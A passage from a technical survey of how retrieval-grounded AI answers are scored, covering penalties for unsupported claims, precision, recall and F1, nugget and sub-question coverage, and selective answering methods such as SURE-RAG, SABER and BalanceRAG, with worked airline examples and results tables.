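| 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | −12 | A and B |
| 9 | 2 | −2 | −28 | A |

C scores highest when λ is below 1/3, B when λ is between 1/3 and 5, and A when λ is above 5. A outscores C once λ exceeds 1.5. Support precision ranks the answers A, B, C for any λ, while full support ranks A first, with B and C tied for last.

Whether to penalize true but unsupported claims is disputed, and the choice can change the winner as much as the size of the penalty can. B's unsupported claim and two of C's are true. If only false claims lose points, B scores 7 and C scores 8 − 2λ, so C leads when λ is below 1/2 and B leads when it is above. A scores below B at every λ.

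A score of this kind can also determine what users see. *GroundedGEO* (2026), a method for re-ranking candidates in AI search, subtracts λ times a measure of unsupported claims from each candidate's original score. The measure is the candidate's number of unsupported claims divided by the largest number of relevant claims in any candidate in the same group. The same λ can therefore penalize an unsupported claim severely in one search and mildly in another, since each one lowers a candidate's score by λ/5 if that largest number is five and by λ/20 if it is 20.

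### How likely a claim must be to be worth stating

The penalty also gives a rule for deciding whether to include a claim. If a claim has probability *p* of being supported, stating it gains one point with probability *p* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving it out scores zero. Stating it therefore raises the expected score only if

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0

which rearranges to

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

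With λ = 1, a model should state a claim only if it is more than 50% likely to be supported. The threshold is 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9.

The same rule explains the values of λ at which the airline answers swap ranks. Going from B to C adds one supported claim and three unsupported ones, so 25% of the net addition is supported, which is the threshold for λ = 1/3. Going from A to B adds five supported claims and one unsupported one, so 83% is supported, which is the threshold for λ = 5. Going from A to C adds six supported claims and four unsupported ones, so 60% is supported, which is the threshold for λ = 1.5.

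The rule assumes that claims are equally valuable, that the value of one does not depend on the others, and that the model can estimate *p*. The last assumption is often wrong, because models tend to overestimate their chances of being right.

Benchmarks have long applied similar penalties to whole answers. CRAG, a test of retrieval-grounded answering that Meta released in 2024, gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. For an answer that is either perfect or wrong, this scoring is the same as setting λ = 1.

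Most tests have no such penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. This is the threshold rule solved for λ. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. The arithmetic is the same as for the airline score, although that score penalises unsupported claims rather than wrong answers.

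Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how the penalty can decide whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. The researchers had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. With no penalty, the safeguard lowered every model's score. GPT-5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.42 points per question because the model withheld some correct answers. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, including GPT-5's, which rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

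These scores imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but also reduced its correct answers by 7 percentage points. The safeguard therefore improves the outcome at any penalty above about 0.07/0.30, or 0.23. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.30 and 0.53. The safeguard is therefore worth using with all four models for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least two-thirds as bad as a correct one is good.

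In the same experiment, the models applied the threshold rule poorly when told about it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Who should set the penalty

Usually the designers of a test or system choose λ. *GroundedGEO*, for example, sets it using development data. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that training with a fixed penalty gives the model one attitude to risk, which users with different needs cannot change. It instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. An earlier method with the same aim failed to make models behave differently at different targets.

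Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the threshold, but mainly to make tests fair. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Stating the threshold can make a test objective even when the number is somewhat arbitrary, and one model may be best at every threshold. Otherwise, the ranking will depend on a preference missing from the prompt.

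However, users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that always supplies one does not show whether a model can work out for itself how much an error would matter. The follow-up paper concedes this and notes that a mistake about an elevator's capacity is worse than one about what an acronym stands for. Errors within a single answer can also differ in seriousness, but a single λ penalises them equally. A traveller who believes Answer C's claim that an airport vet can issue missing papers may be unable to board, whereas one who believes that the airline lends carriers at the gate may only have to buy a carrier at the last minute.

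Benchmark designers cannot know these consequences for every reader, so they should publish how many claims were supported and unsupported along with any score. The operator of an airline assistant could then choose λ based on how much errors harm its passengers. A rough estimate of λ would often be enough, since B is the best of the three answers for any λ between 1/3 and 5.

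## Measuring what an answer leaves out

Support precision and full support don't measure missing facts, which is why Answer A in the airline example could come first on both with only two claims. To count omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should have contained. A program can produce a complete list for a few subjects, but for others someone has to decide what belongs on it. Some tests use no list and only check whether the answer addresses the question.

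### Fact coverage and F1

Let *K* be the number of facts that a complete answer needs and *S* the number that the answer states with support. Fact coverage is *S*/*K*, which most researchers call recall. The usual way to combine precision *P* with recall *R* is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high precision cannot make up for low recall. In the airline example, every supported claim states a different needed fact, so the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*N* + *K*) for an answer with *N* claims.

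| Answer | Precision, by support | Recall, by support | F1, by support | Precision, by truth | Recall, by truth | F1, by truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 | 2/10 | 0.33 | 2/2 | 2/10 | 0.33 |
| B | 7/8 | 7/10 | 0.78 | 8/8 | 8/10 | 0.89 |
| C | 8/12 | 8/10 | 0.73 | 10/12 | 10/10 | 0.91 |

A drops to last place whether or not true but unsupported claims earn credit. B leads if they don't, but if they do, C leads because the extra facts give it all ten and add more to its score than its two false claims subtract.

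F1 penalizes unsupported claims lightly. Suppose an answer could add a claim that, if supported, would supply a missing fact. Adding it raises the expected F1 whenever its probability of being supported is above *S* / (*N* + *K*), which is half the answer's current F1. This threshold is 39% for B and can never exceed 50%, so F1 implies a penalty weight of at most 1. An operator who considers an unsupported claim several times as bad as a supported one is good should look at precision and fact coverage separately.

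### Formula 1 races and weather forecasts

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured recall on Formula 1 racing, a subject where a program can list the relevant facts. (Below, "F1" means the score, not the sport.) The program used timing data from 157 races to extract 7,253 cases to explain, most of them decisions such as when to change tyres or whether to stop before a rival does. Each case came with a list of facts. For a move against a rival, the list contained the laps on which the two drivers stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

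Six models received the data for a sample of 207 test cases and explained the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The prompt told them to use only the data and gave no instruction about length. A language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data. Recall was the share of listed facts that the explanation stated correctly.

| Model | English: precision | Recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Recall | F1 |
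|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

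Santillana's headline finding, that the most precise model came last by F1, holds only in Portuguese. In that language, Grok 4.3 was the most precise model but covered only 46% of the relevant facts. It led GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 in precision and trailed Gemini by only 0.009 in F1. In English and Spanish, the most precise model came second by F1.

Claude's results are a better example. In both Spanish and Portuguese, it had the lowest precision of the six models but the highest F1, because it covered 83–84% of the facts. No other model covered more than 52% in Portuguese. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision but came third on F1. The English figures are less comparable because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the inputs to Grok and DeepSeek.

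Santillana repeated the test with five of the models on 150 US government weather records per language. Each record gave the temperature, wind, chance of rain or snow, and state of the sky. Grok was the most precise model in all three languages, at 94–98%, but stated only about half of the facts. DeepSeek was the least precise in English and Spanish but had the highest F1 in both. The most precise model never had the lowest F1 this time, which Santillana attributes to the records having fewer facts to omit.

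To test whether the models gave short explanations because nobody had asked for long ones, Santillana told five models to state every fact that the racing data supported. Average recall in English fell from 60% to 47%. Only Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini improved, by 9 and 10 percentage points, while Grok's recall fell from 84% to 27%.

Measurement error may partly explain the surprising result that asking a model for every fact appeared to make it leave out most of them. Santillana warns that failed extractions could count as zero coverage when the extraction service was overloaded, and that this reversed a ranking until the explanations were scored again. Such failures could lower recall without lowering precision, and precision did not fall for any of the five models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that prompting for thoroughness fails in general.

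The fact lists are also complete only for the types of fact the program looks for. One model said a driver's teammate was Verstappen and described the effect on the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the program had no category for them, so the explanation still had perfect precision. A model can be trained to match a fixed list, too. After training on template texts that state the listed facts, a model with only a billion weights reached an F1 of 0.98, higher than any of the six large models. Santillana cautions that the small model may have learned little more than the template.

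Another way to have a complete list is to give the model the claims its text should draw on, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* does. An evaluator then knows in advance what the text may contain. Leading models still added to or contradicted the supplied claims in over 70% of the texts they wrote.

### A gate against evasive answers

In FACTS Grounding, the test of responses about a single document, Jacovi and colleagues use three judge models, rather than a list of expected facts, to decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. If all three judge it insufficient, the response counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue that quarter. The document supports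 this, but the response doesn't give the reasons the user asked for.

In the first version of the test, this rule lowered the average scores of nine models by 0.4 to 2.9 points. This moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental.

The judges were poor at recognising evasive responses. They were right on 67–70% of 450 human-labelled responses. Their error rates imply that one label was twice as common as the other, so a judge that always gave the more common label would have been right 67% of the time. If the rarer label was "ineligible", as the small effect on the scores suggests, each judge caught only 19–37% of the evasive responses. The rule excludes a response only if all three judges agree, so it could have caught at most 19%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule so that the test would focus on grounding and exclude only the worst responses.

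Even with perfect judges, a yes-or-no gate would not measure how much an answer leaves out. Answer A gives the traveller a weight limit and a fee, so it might well pass. It would then score 1, while B and C would score 0 because each contains an unsupported claim. If the gate rejected A, all three would score 0. Either way, the score does not show that B states five more supported facts than A.

In FACTS Multimodal, a related test by Cheng and colleagues, models answer questions about images. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a judge model checks whether the response covers enough of them and whether it contradicts anything known. A response has to pass both checks, but the researchers also publish the pass rate for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check more often than GPT-5 (67.7% against 59.9%), and GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against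 58.8%). The combined scores, 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5, don't show this difference.

### Sub-questions

For an open question such as "Are fresh or frozen vegetables healthier?", nobody can enumerate every relevant fact. Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, had GPT-4 write a list of sub-questions instead, about 20 for each of 200 questions. GPT-4 then sorted them into three types. How freezing affects nutrients is a core sub-question, the methods used to freeze vegetables are background, and differences in cost and taste are a follow-up. For each type,

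sub-question coverage = sub-questions the answer addresses / all sub-questions of that type

The researchers asked three search assistants for answers of about 300 words. You.com's answers covered 42% of core sub-questions, 20% of background ones and 14% of follow-ups.

Sorting the sub-questions is partly subjective. When five people classified 200 of them, each person agreed with the majority only 74.6% of the time on average. GPT-4, after seeing some examples, agreed with the majority on 84.8%. It also judged whether the answers addressed each sub-question, and matched human judgments on 83% of 100 samples.

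The type of sub-question matters because users do not want everything that is relevant. Xie and colleagues found that covering core sub-questions had the strongest positive association with people's preferences between answers, while covering follow-ups had a negative one. A score that weighted the types accordingly matched people's preferences 82% of the time. However, the score does not check whether the sources support the answer, so an invented reply to a core sub-question could earn full credit.

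### Nuggets

The TREC RAG track is an annual comparison of retrieval-grounded systems, with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its lists consist of "nuggets", short statements of key information. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how the organisers compile them. Several language models extract candidate nuggets from documents that bear on the question, and one of them then merges the lists. The models label each nugget "vital" if a good answer needs it and "okay" if it merely helps. In the partly manual version, NIST assessors then rewrite nuggets, split them and change their labels. The main score is

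strict vital recall = vital nuggets the answer fully states / all vital nuggets

Strict vital recall gives no credit for partial matches. Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with a request about the effects of sport on society. The sample answer fully states one vital nugget, that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. It only partly states two others, on national pride and business interests, so its strict vital recall is 1/3. The track also groups nuggets by subtopic and counts a subtopic as covered if the answer fully states any of its nuggets. The same answer covers two of the four subtopics.

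The track uses "support" to mean that an answer matches a nugget, whether or not the evidence backs the answer. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) states that nugget scores do not account for hallucinations. A separate evaluation compares sentences with the documents they cite. One of its measures, "weighted recall", is the share of the answer's sentences that the cited documents support, so despite its name it does not count omissions.

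Models and people write very different lists of nuggets. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same 25 topics with both kinds of list. The median system covered 48.8% of the vital nuggets written by people and 15.5% of those written by models. The same model matched answers to nuggets in both cases, so the difference comes from the lists.

The researchers' own seven systems ranked in almost the same order with model-written nuggets as with human-written ones, but the gaps between their scores changed. One system built on GPT-5.6 covered 69.1% of the vital nuggets when humans wrote them and 64.4% when a model did. For one built on the open model GLM-5, coverage was 55.0% and 28.8%. An automatic list may therefore be good enough for ranking systems, as the strong correlation with human scores in the 2024 track also suggests, but a buyer cannot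 use it to determine how much a system leaves out.

Longer answers tended to cover more nuggets, especially with the automatic lists, and the score does not penalise length. On another 17 topics, the GLM-5 system covered 85.3% of the vital items and a second GPT-5.6 system covered 89.2%, but human assessors preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of the topics. Its reports were shorter and easier to read, though Zendel and colleagues could not show that this explained the preference. On the 25 topics with human-written nuggets, assessors who had written the lists before comparing answers leaned towards the GPT-5.6 system. That difference could be due to chance, and the topics had changed as well as the procedure.

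### Reference answers

Another source for the list is a model answer to the same question. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RagChecker*, split both the system's answer and a reference answer into claims and compare them:

recall = reference claims found in the answer / all reference claims

precision = answer claims found in the reference / all answer claims

Whoever writes the reference answer therefore decides what counts as left out. In six of the ten subject areas in the researchers' test, GPT-4 had expanded short answers into long ones, so the list includes material that GPT-4 added.

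If the airline's reference answer states all ten facts, these formulas give the truth-based F1 scores, and C has the highest. These scores don't depend on the retrieved passages. Ru and colleagues separately report the share of claims that the passages support.

A gap in the reference answer also distorts both recall and precision. If the reference answer left out the check-in desk, C would earn no recall for naming it, and its correct, well-supported claim would lower its precision. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, avoid the precision problem by checking claims against a knowledge source and comparing them separately with a list of aspects the answer should cover.

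### A target number instead of a list

F1@K needs no list at all. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with SAFE, one of the claim-checking methods described earlier, and LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want, and recall becomes

*R*ₖ = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of *R*ₖ and support precision, or zero if the answer has no supported claims. Supported claims beyond *K* bring no further recall. For the airline answers, the choice of *K* decides the winner:

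| *K* | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | A |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.73 | B |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B and C |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | C |

A small *K* favours cautious answers, as a high penalty weight does, and a large *K* favours long ones, as a low weight does. Because there is no list, any supported claim counts, so an answer could reach *K* with obvious statements about the airline and never mention the weight limit. F1@K is therefore useful for comparing how much supported material systems produce, but it measures fact coverage only if most of that material is relevant.

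### Facts that the passages do not contain

The airline's passages do not cover the vaccination or the microchip, so a system that uses only these passages can state at most eight of the ten needed facts. The best possible answer from them, with eight supported claims and no others, has an F1 of only 0.89. Whether this limit is fair depends on what the score is used for.

| Answer | F1, ten needed facts | F1, eight facts in the passages |
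|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Leaving the two facts out of the denominator isolates the model's writing from the search. Ru and colleagues do this with a measure they call context utilization:

context utilization = reference claims found in both the passages and the answer / reference claims found in the passages

Context utilization is 2/8 for A, 7/8 for B and 8/8 for C. But it cannot be used to compare products that search differently, because a worse search shortens the list of facts that the answer is scored against. If the search had found only the weight limit and the fee, A would have a context utilization of 100%.

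You.com's coverage score depends on which core sub-questions are counted. Its retrieved passages covered 65% of them, and its answers covered 51% of the ones in the passages. Its answers covered 42% of all core sub-questions, which is the figure that matters to a user. Another 32% were in the passages but missing from the answers, and 26% were in neither, so a developer can see that more sub-questions were lost in writing the answers than in the search.

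The TREC track takes a middle approach by drawing its nuggets from relevant documents anywhere in the collection. A system therefore loses credit for facts that its search missed, but not for facts that no document contains. Every system has the same denominator, so this is a sensible way to compare systems that search the same documents.

To judge a product, evaluators should include in the denominator every fact the user needs, even if the documents omit it. A traveller whose dog needs a microchip to enter the country has to know this whether or not the airline's documents mention it. However, a model can supply a missing fact only from memory, and a score based on truth gives it credit for doing so. Requiring support from the documents removes that incentive, but then an answer that says nothing about microchips scores the same as one that tells the traveller the documents do not cover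 them. None of these formulas gives credit for that warning, which would at least prompt the traveller to look elsewhere.

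## Choosing which questions to answer

A system can lower its share of bad answers by declining the questions it would probably get wrong, which researchers call selective answering. The system accepts or declines each question as a whole; a later section covers models that withhold only part of an answer.

The system gives each question a score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold, τ. Two rates describe the result. One is the answer rate, and the other is

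selective risk = bad answers / questions answered

Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers and, if the score is informative, lowers the selective risk. The evaluator decides what makes an answer bad. In most of the studies below, an answer is bad if it disagrees with a reference answer, so a low selective risk does not always mean that the evidence supports the answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

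Suppose two airline assistants, X and Y, answer the same ten questions, and a checker marks each answer good or bad. The table lists each assistant's answers from highest score to lowest. Each row shows the result of lowering the threshold just enough to include one more answer.

| Answer rate | X: score | X: answer | X: selective risk | Y: answer | Y: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | good | 0% | bad | 100% |
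| 20% | 0.94 | good | 0% | good | 50% |
| 30% | 0.90 | good | 0% | good | 33% |
| 40% | 0.85 | good | 0% | good | 25% |
| 50% | 0.78 | bad | 20% | good | 20% |
| 60% | 0.70 | bad | 33% | good | 17% |
| 70% | 0.61 | good | 29% | good | 14% |
| 80% | 0.52 | bad | 38% | bad | 25% |
| 90% | 0.40 | bad | 44% | good | 22% |
| 100% | 0.31 | good | 40% | bad | 30% |

Each assistant's risk-coverage curve plots its selective risk against its answer rate, which is usually called "coverage". The table omits Y's scores because only their order affects the curve.

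The two curves cross at an answer rate of 50%. X is safer below that rate and Y above it. A test at 40% would favour X and one at 70% would favour Y, so a comparison at a single operating point (one threshold for each system) cannot rank them. The average risk over the whole curve can also mislead. X has the lower average, 20% against 34%, but Y is safer for anyone who wants at least six of the ten questions answered.

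One way to choose between them is to count 1 for each good answer and subtract a penalty, λ, for each bad one. X's best total is 4, from four answers (unless λ is very small). Y's total is 6 − λ with seven answers and 7 − 2λ with nine. Y is therefore the better choice if λ is below 2, and X if it is above 2. Y's highest-scoring answer is bad, so no threshold brings its risk below 14%.

### Uncertainty as the score

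The score that takes the least compute is the model's own uncertainty. One measure of it is perplexity, which is high if the model assigned low probabilities to the words of the answer. Another is semantic entropy, which here measures how much several sampled answers to one question differ in meaning. A system can also prompt the model to rate its own knowledge.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026) found in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* that perplexity distinguishes supported from unsupported answers only under some conditions. They gave four small models questions with retrieved passages and collected answers that the passages supported. They then had a model change a detail in each answer so that the passages no longer supported it. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random unsupported answer has a higher perplexity than a random supported one,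 where 0.5 is no better than chance. On answers of matched length, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91.

When the models received only the top-ranked passage and wrote their own errors, AUROC fell to 0.29 for Gemma-3-4B on one question set and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B on another. At 0.20, the unsupported answer is scored as safer than the supported one in four pairs out of five, so a threshold would let through the wrong answers. The passage often lacked the fact needed to answer the question, and the model filled the gap fluently from memory. With two passages, AUROC recovered to about 0.75 for both models.

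These were the two worst of eight combinations of model and question set, and only seven of Qwen's 100 answers were supported, so the exact values are uncertain. But the weakness also appeared in human-labelled data, where perplexity averaged only 0.58 on 875 answers from RAGTruth. Confidence is therefore least useful when the search has failed, which is when declining to answer matters most.

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested self-rating on eleven models without retrieval, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed what it needed to know to answer a question, rated its knowledge of each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average rating reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%.

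Part of that reduction comes from answering fewer questions, since declining as many at random would have lowered the figure to about 11.5%. As a share of the questions answered, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, a reduction of 21%. Right answers also fell, from 86.9% to 78.7% of all questions, so the models lost about two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. The threshold also gave little control, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the answer rate only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

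### Checking whether the passages suffice

A system can also check the passages before it writes anything. Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in them. Unlike an entailment test, this check doesn't need an answer to compare with the passages. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because that could be Paris, Texas. If the passage also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless they show which version applies. Sufficient passages can still lead to a wrong answer, because the definition doesn't require them to be true.

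Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its instructions, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. An entailment model that also received the correct answer agreed on 83%.

Declining to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, since the leading models of 2024 were right 35–62% of the time in such cases. Memory does not fully explain this, because models still gave some correct answers after Joren and colleagues removed the questions the models could answer without passages. They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%. For an operator who requires answers to be supported by the passages, the sufficiency label alone is more suitable.

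Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, scored passages by whether they lead a model to the right answer even when the question is misleading, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" They rewrote each training question in five misleading ways and had a model answer every version from each candidate passage. A passage's score was the share of versions the model answered correctly, and they trained a small model to predict that score. The system declines to answer if no passage's predicted score reaches the threshold.

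They tested it on 3,610 questions with a false assumption or a distracting sentence. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

| Answer rate | Right, of questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 80% | 62.0% | 49.6% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39.0% | 11.0% |

Declining the lowest-scoring fifth of questions gives up 3 right answers per 100 questions and avoids 17 wrong ones. Declining the lowest-scoring half gives up about another 11 right answers and avoids 19 more wrong ones. The first step is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, but the second is worthwhile only if it does more than half as much. With an ordinary relevance score, raising the threshold reduced the number of answers but made the remaining ones barely more reliable. The test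 questions were produced by the same kinds of rewriting as the training questions, so the gain may be smaller on real questions.

### SURE-RAG: checking the finished answer

A verifier scores an answer after the model has written it but before the user sees it. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes one for short answers that need facts from several passages. A small entailment model compares the answer with each passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. A simple statistical classifier then combines these estimates with measures of how much the passages conflict and how uncertain the retrieval was, and labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The system responds only if the label is "supported" and the score, which is the probability of support minus a penalty for uncertainty, reaches the threshold.

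The second model combines the passages because simpler methods fail. A system that uses the highest support from any passage accepts an answer when one passage looks right but another needed fact is missing. If it averages support instead, irrelevant passages can hide a clear contradiction.

Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 examples from 900 questions. Some had all the necessary evidence, while others lacked a needed fact, had only off-target passages, or paired the evidence with an altered answer. An answer counted as bad if the passages did not establish it, so selective risk in this study measures how often the answers given are unsupported.

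| Method | Risk at 30% answered | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest support from any passage | 31.8% | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Average over passages | 25.9% | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4% | 36.0% | 54.6% |

These curves also cross, with SURE-RAG clearly safest at 30% coverage but slightly worse than the other two at 70%. The gap at 70% means little. The figures imply that only about a third of the answers were supported, so any method that lets through 70% of them must have a risk of more than half.

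SURE-RAG's advantage may not carry over to other errors. It classified these examples better than GPT-4o did, with a macro-F1 of 0.90 against 0.73. But on HaluBench, a set of more natural answers, GPT-4o was better at catching bad answers, with an F1 of 0.74 against SURE-RAG's 0.33. Part of SURE-RAG's 0.90 also came from retrieval scores that reflected how the researchers had constructed the examples. Without those scores, its macro-F1 fell to 0.84.

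### SABER: choosing between memory and passages

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that lets the system answer from memory when the passages seem unreliable. SABER has a model answer each question from memory alone and then from the passages alone. It samples three lines of reasoning for each answer and has the model reread them. Two small predictors then use the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. SABER gives the more probable answer, or declines if both probabilities are below 0.5.

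The researchers tested four open models on about 69,000 pairs of questions and passages. In many pairs, the passage conflicts with the model's memory. They scored the answers with λ = 1. The table compares SABER with the runner-up, Implicit-SCR, a prompt that instructs the model to weigh both sources and allows it to answer "I don't know". The last two columns are calculated from the answer rate and risk.

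| Model and method | Answer rate | Selective risk | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Implicit-SCR | 59.8% | 28.8% | 42.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SABER | 58.5% | 12.9% | 51.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Implicit-SCR | 81.6% | 38.5% | 50.2% | 31.4% |

With Qwen, SABER gives about as many right answers as the prompt and a quarter as many wrong ones. At these operating points, SABER gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the prompt with all four models, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. When Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.95, SABER's risk was 19–53% lower than the prompt's at the same answer rate, depending on the model.

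The predictors learned from labelled examples in the same five datasets, so the comparison with an untrained prompt is somewhat uneven. SABER also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models as a service do not usually provide. It aims for correct answers, so an answer drawn from memory may have no support in the passages.

### BalanceRAG: certifying a level of risk

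The methods above lower the risk but do not guarantee a particular level. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) chooses thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The system first answers without retrieval and accepts the answer if its uncertainty, by default the semantic entropy, is at most *t*₁. Otherwise it retrieves passages, answers again and accepts the new answer if its uncertainty is at most *t*₂. If both checks fail, it declines to answer.

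To choose the pair (*t*₁, *t*₂), BalanceRAG uses calibration questions with known answers. For each candidate pair, it counts the accepted answers, *M*, and the wrong ones among them, *K*. It then calculates how likely *K* or fewer errors would be if the true selective risk equalled the target, α:

*p* = P(Binomial(*M*, α) ≤ *K*)

A small *p* is evidence that the true risk is below α. A low observed risk is not enough by itself, because a small sample can contain no errors by chance. Assistant X's four highest-scoring answers were all good, but an assistant with a true risk of 10% would get four good answers out of four 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The probability of such an assistant making no errors falls below 10% only with 22 or more answers.

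Testing many pairs raises the chance that one will pass by luck. BalanceRAG therefore fixes an overall error allowance, δ, and certifies a pair only if *p* is within that pair's share of it. When a pair passes, its share moves to neighbouring pairs with looser thresholds. Among the certified pairs, BalanceRAG picks the one that accepts the most answers. The guarantee is

P(selective risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

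With α and δ both set to 10%, the calibration has at least a 90% chance of yielding thresholds with a true selective risk of 10% or less. The guarantee covers the average over future questions, so an individual answer may be much less reliable. It also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. If users start asking about something new, or the operator changes the model or the documents, the thresholds need recalibrating.

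The table shows how many correct answers Llama-3.2-3B kept at several target risks. "None" means that no threshold qualified. Stage-by-stage calibration sets *t*₁ and *t*₂ separately.

| Question set and target risk | Memory only | Always retrieve | Stage by stage | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | 988 | 1,390 | 1,028 | 1,643 |
| TriviaQA, 15% | 1,371 | 1,876 | 1,917 | 2,073 |
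| SQuAD v2, 11% | none | 1,546 | none | 1,484 |
| SQuAD v2, 15% | 137 | 1,755 | 1,744 | 1,745 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | none | 489 | none | 447 |
| Natural Questions, 19% | 134 | 615 | 590 | 615 |

No threshold qualifies if even the most confident answers contain too many errors, or if there are too few calibration questions to rule that out. The operator then has to accept a higher risk, label more questions or leave the system off. BalanceRAG found a qualifying pair of thresholds at risk targets where stage-by-stage calibration failed. But it kept the largest number of correct answers only on TriviaQA, where the model's memory is useful. On the other two datasets, always retrieving kept as many or more.

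BalanceRAG certifies the rate of wrong answers, judged by their similarity to a reference answer. On TriviaQA with a 15% target, Llama-3.2-3B gave 54% of its answers from memory, with no retrieved evidence. An operator could certify support instead by always retrieving and having a judge label the calibration answers as supported or not. The certificate would then be only as reliable as the judge. Filters for single claims, which the next section covers, offer similar guarantees.

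### How declining reorders the FACTS Search ranking

Commercial models differ in how readily they decline to answer, and this can change which one looks best. In FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same search tool and 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without one. A judge model compared each response with a reference answer, so the results measure correctness, not whether the retrieved pages supported the answers. The results date from December 2025, and newer models have since replaced those in the table. The "wrong" column is the remainder after subtracting correct answers and declined questions.

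| Model | Right, of all questions | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
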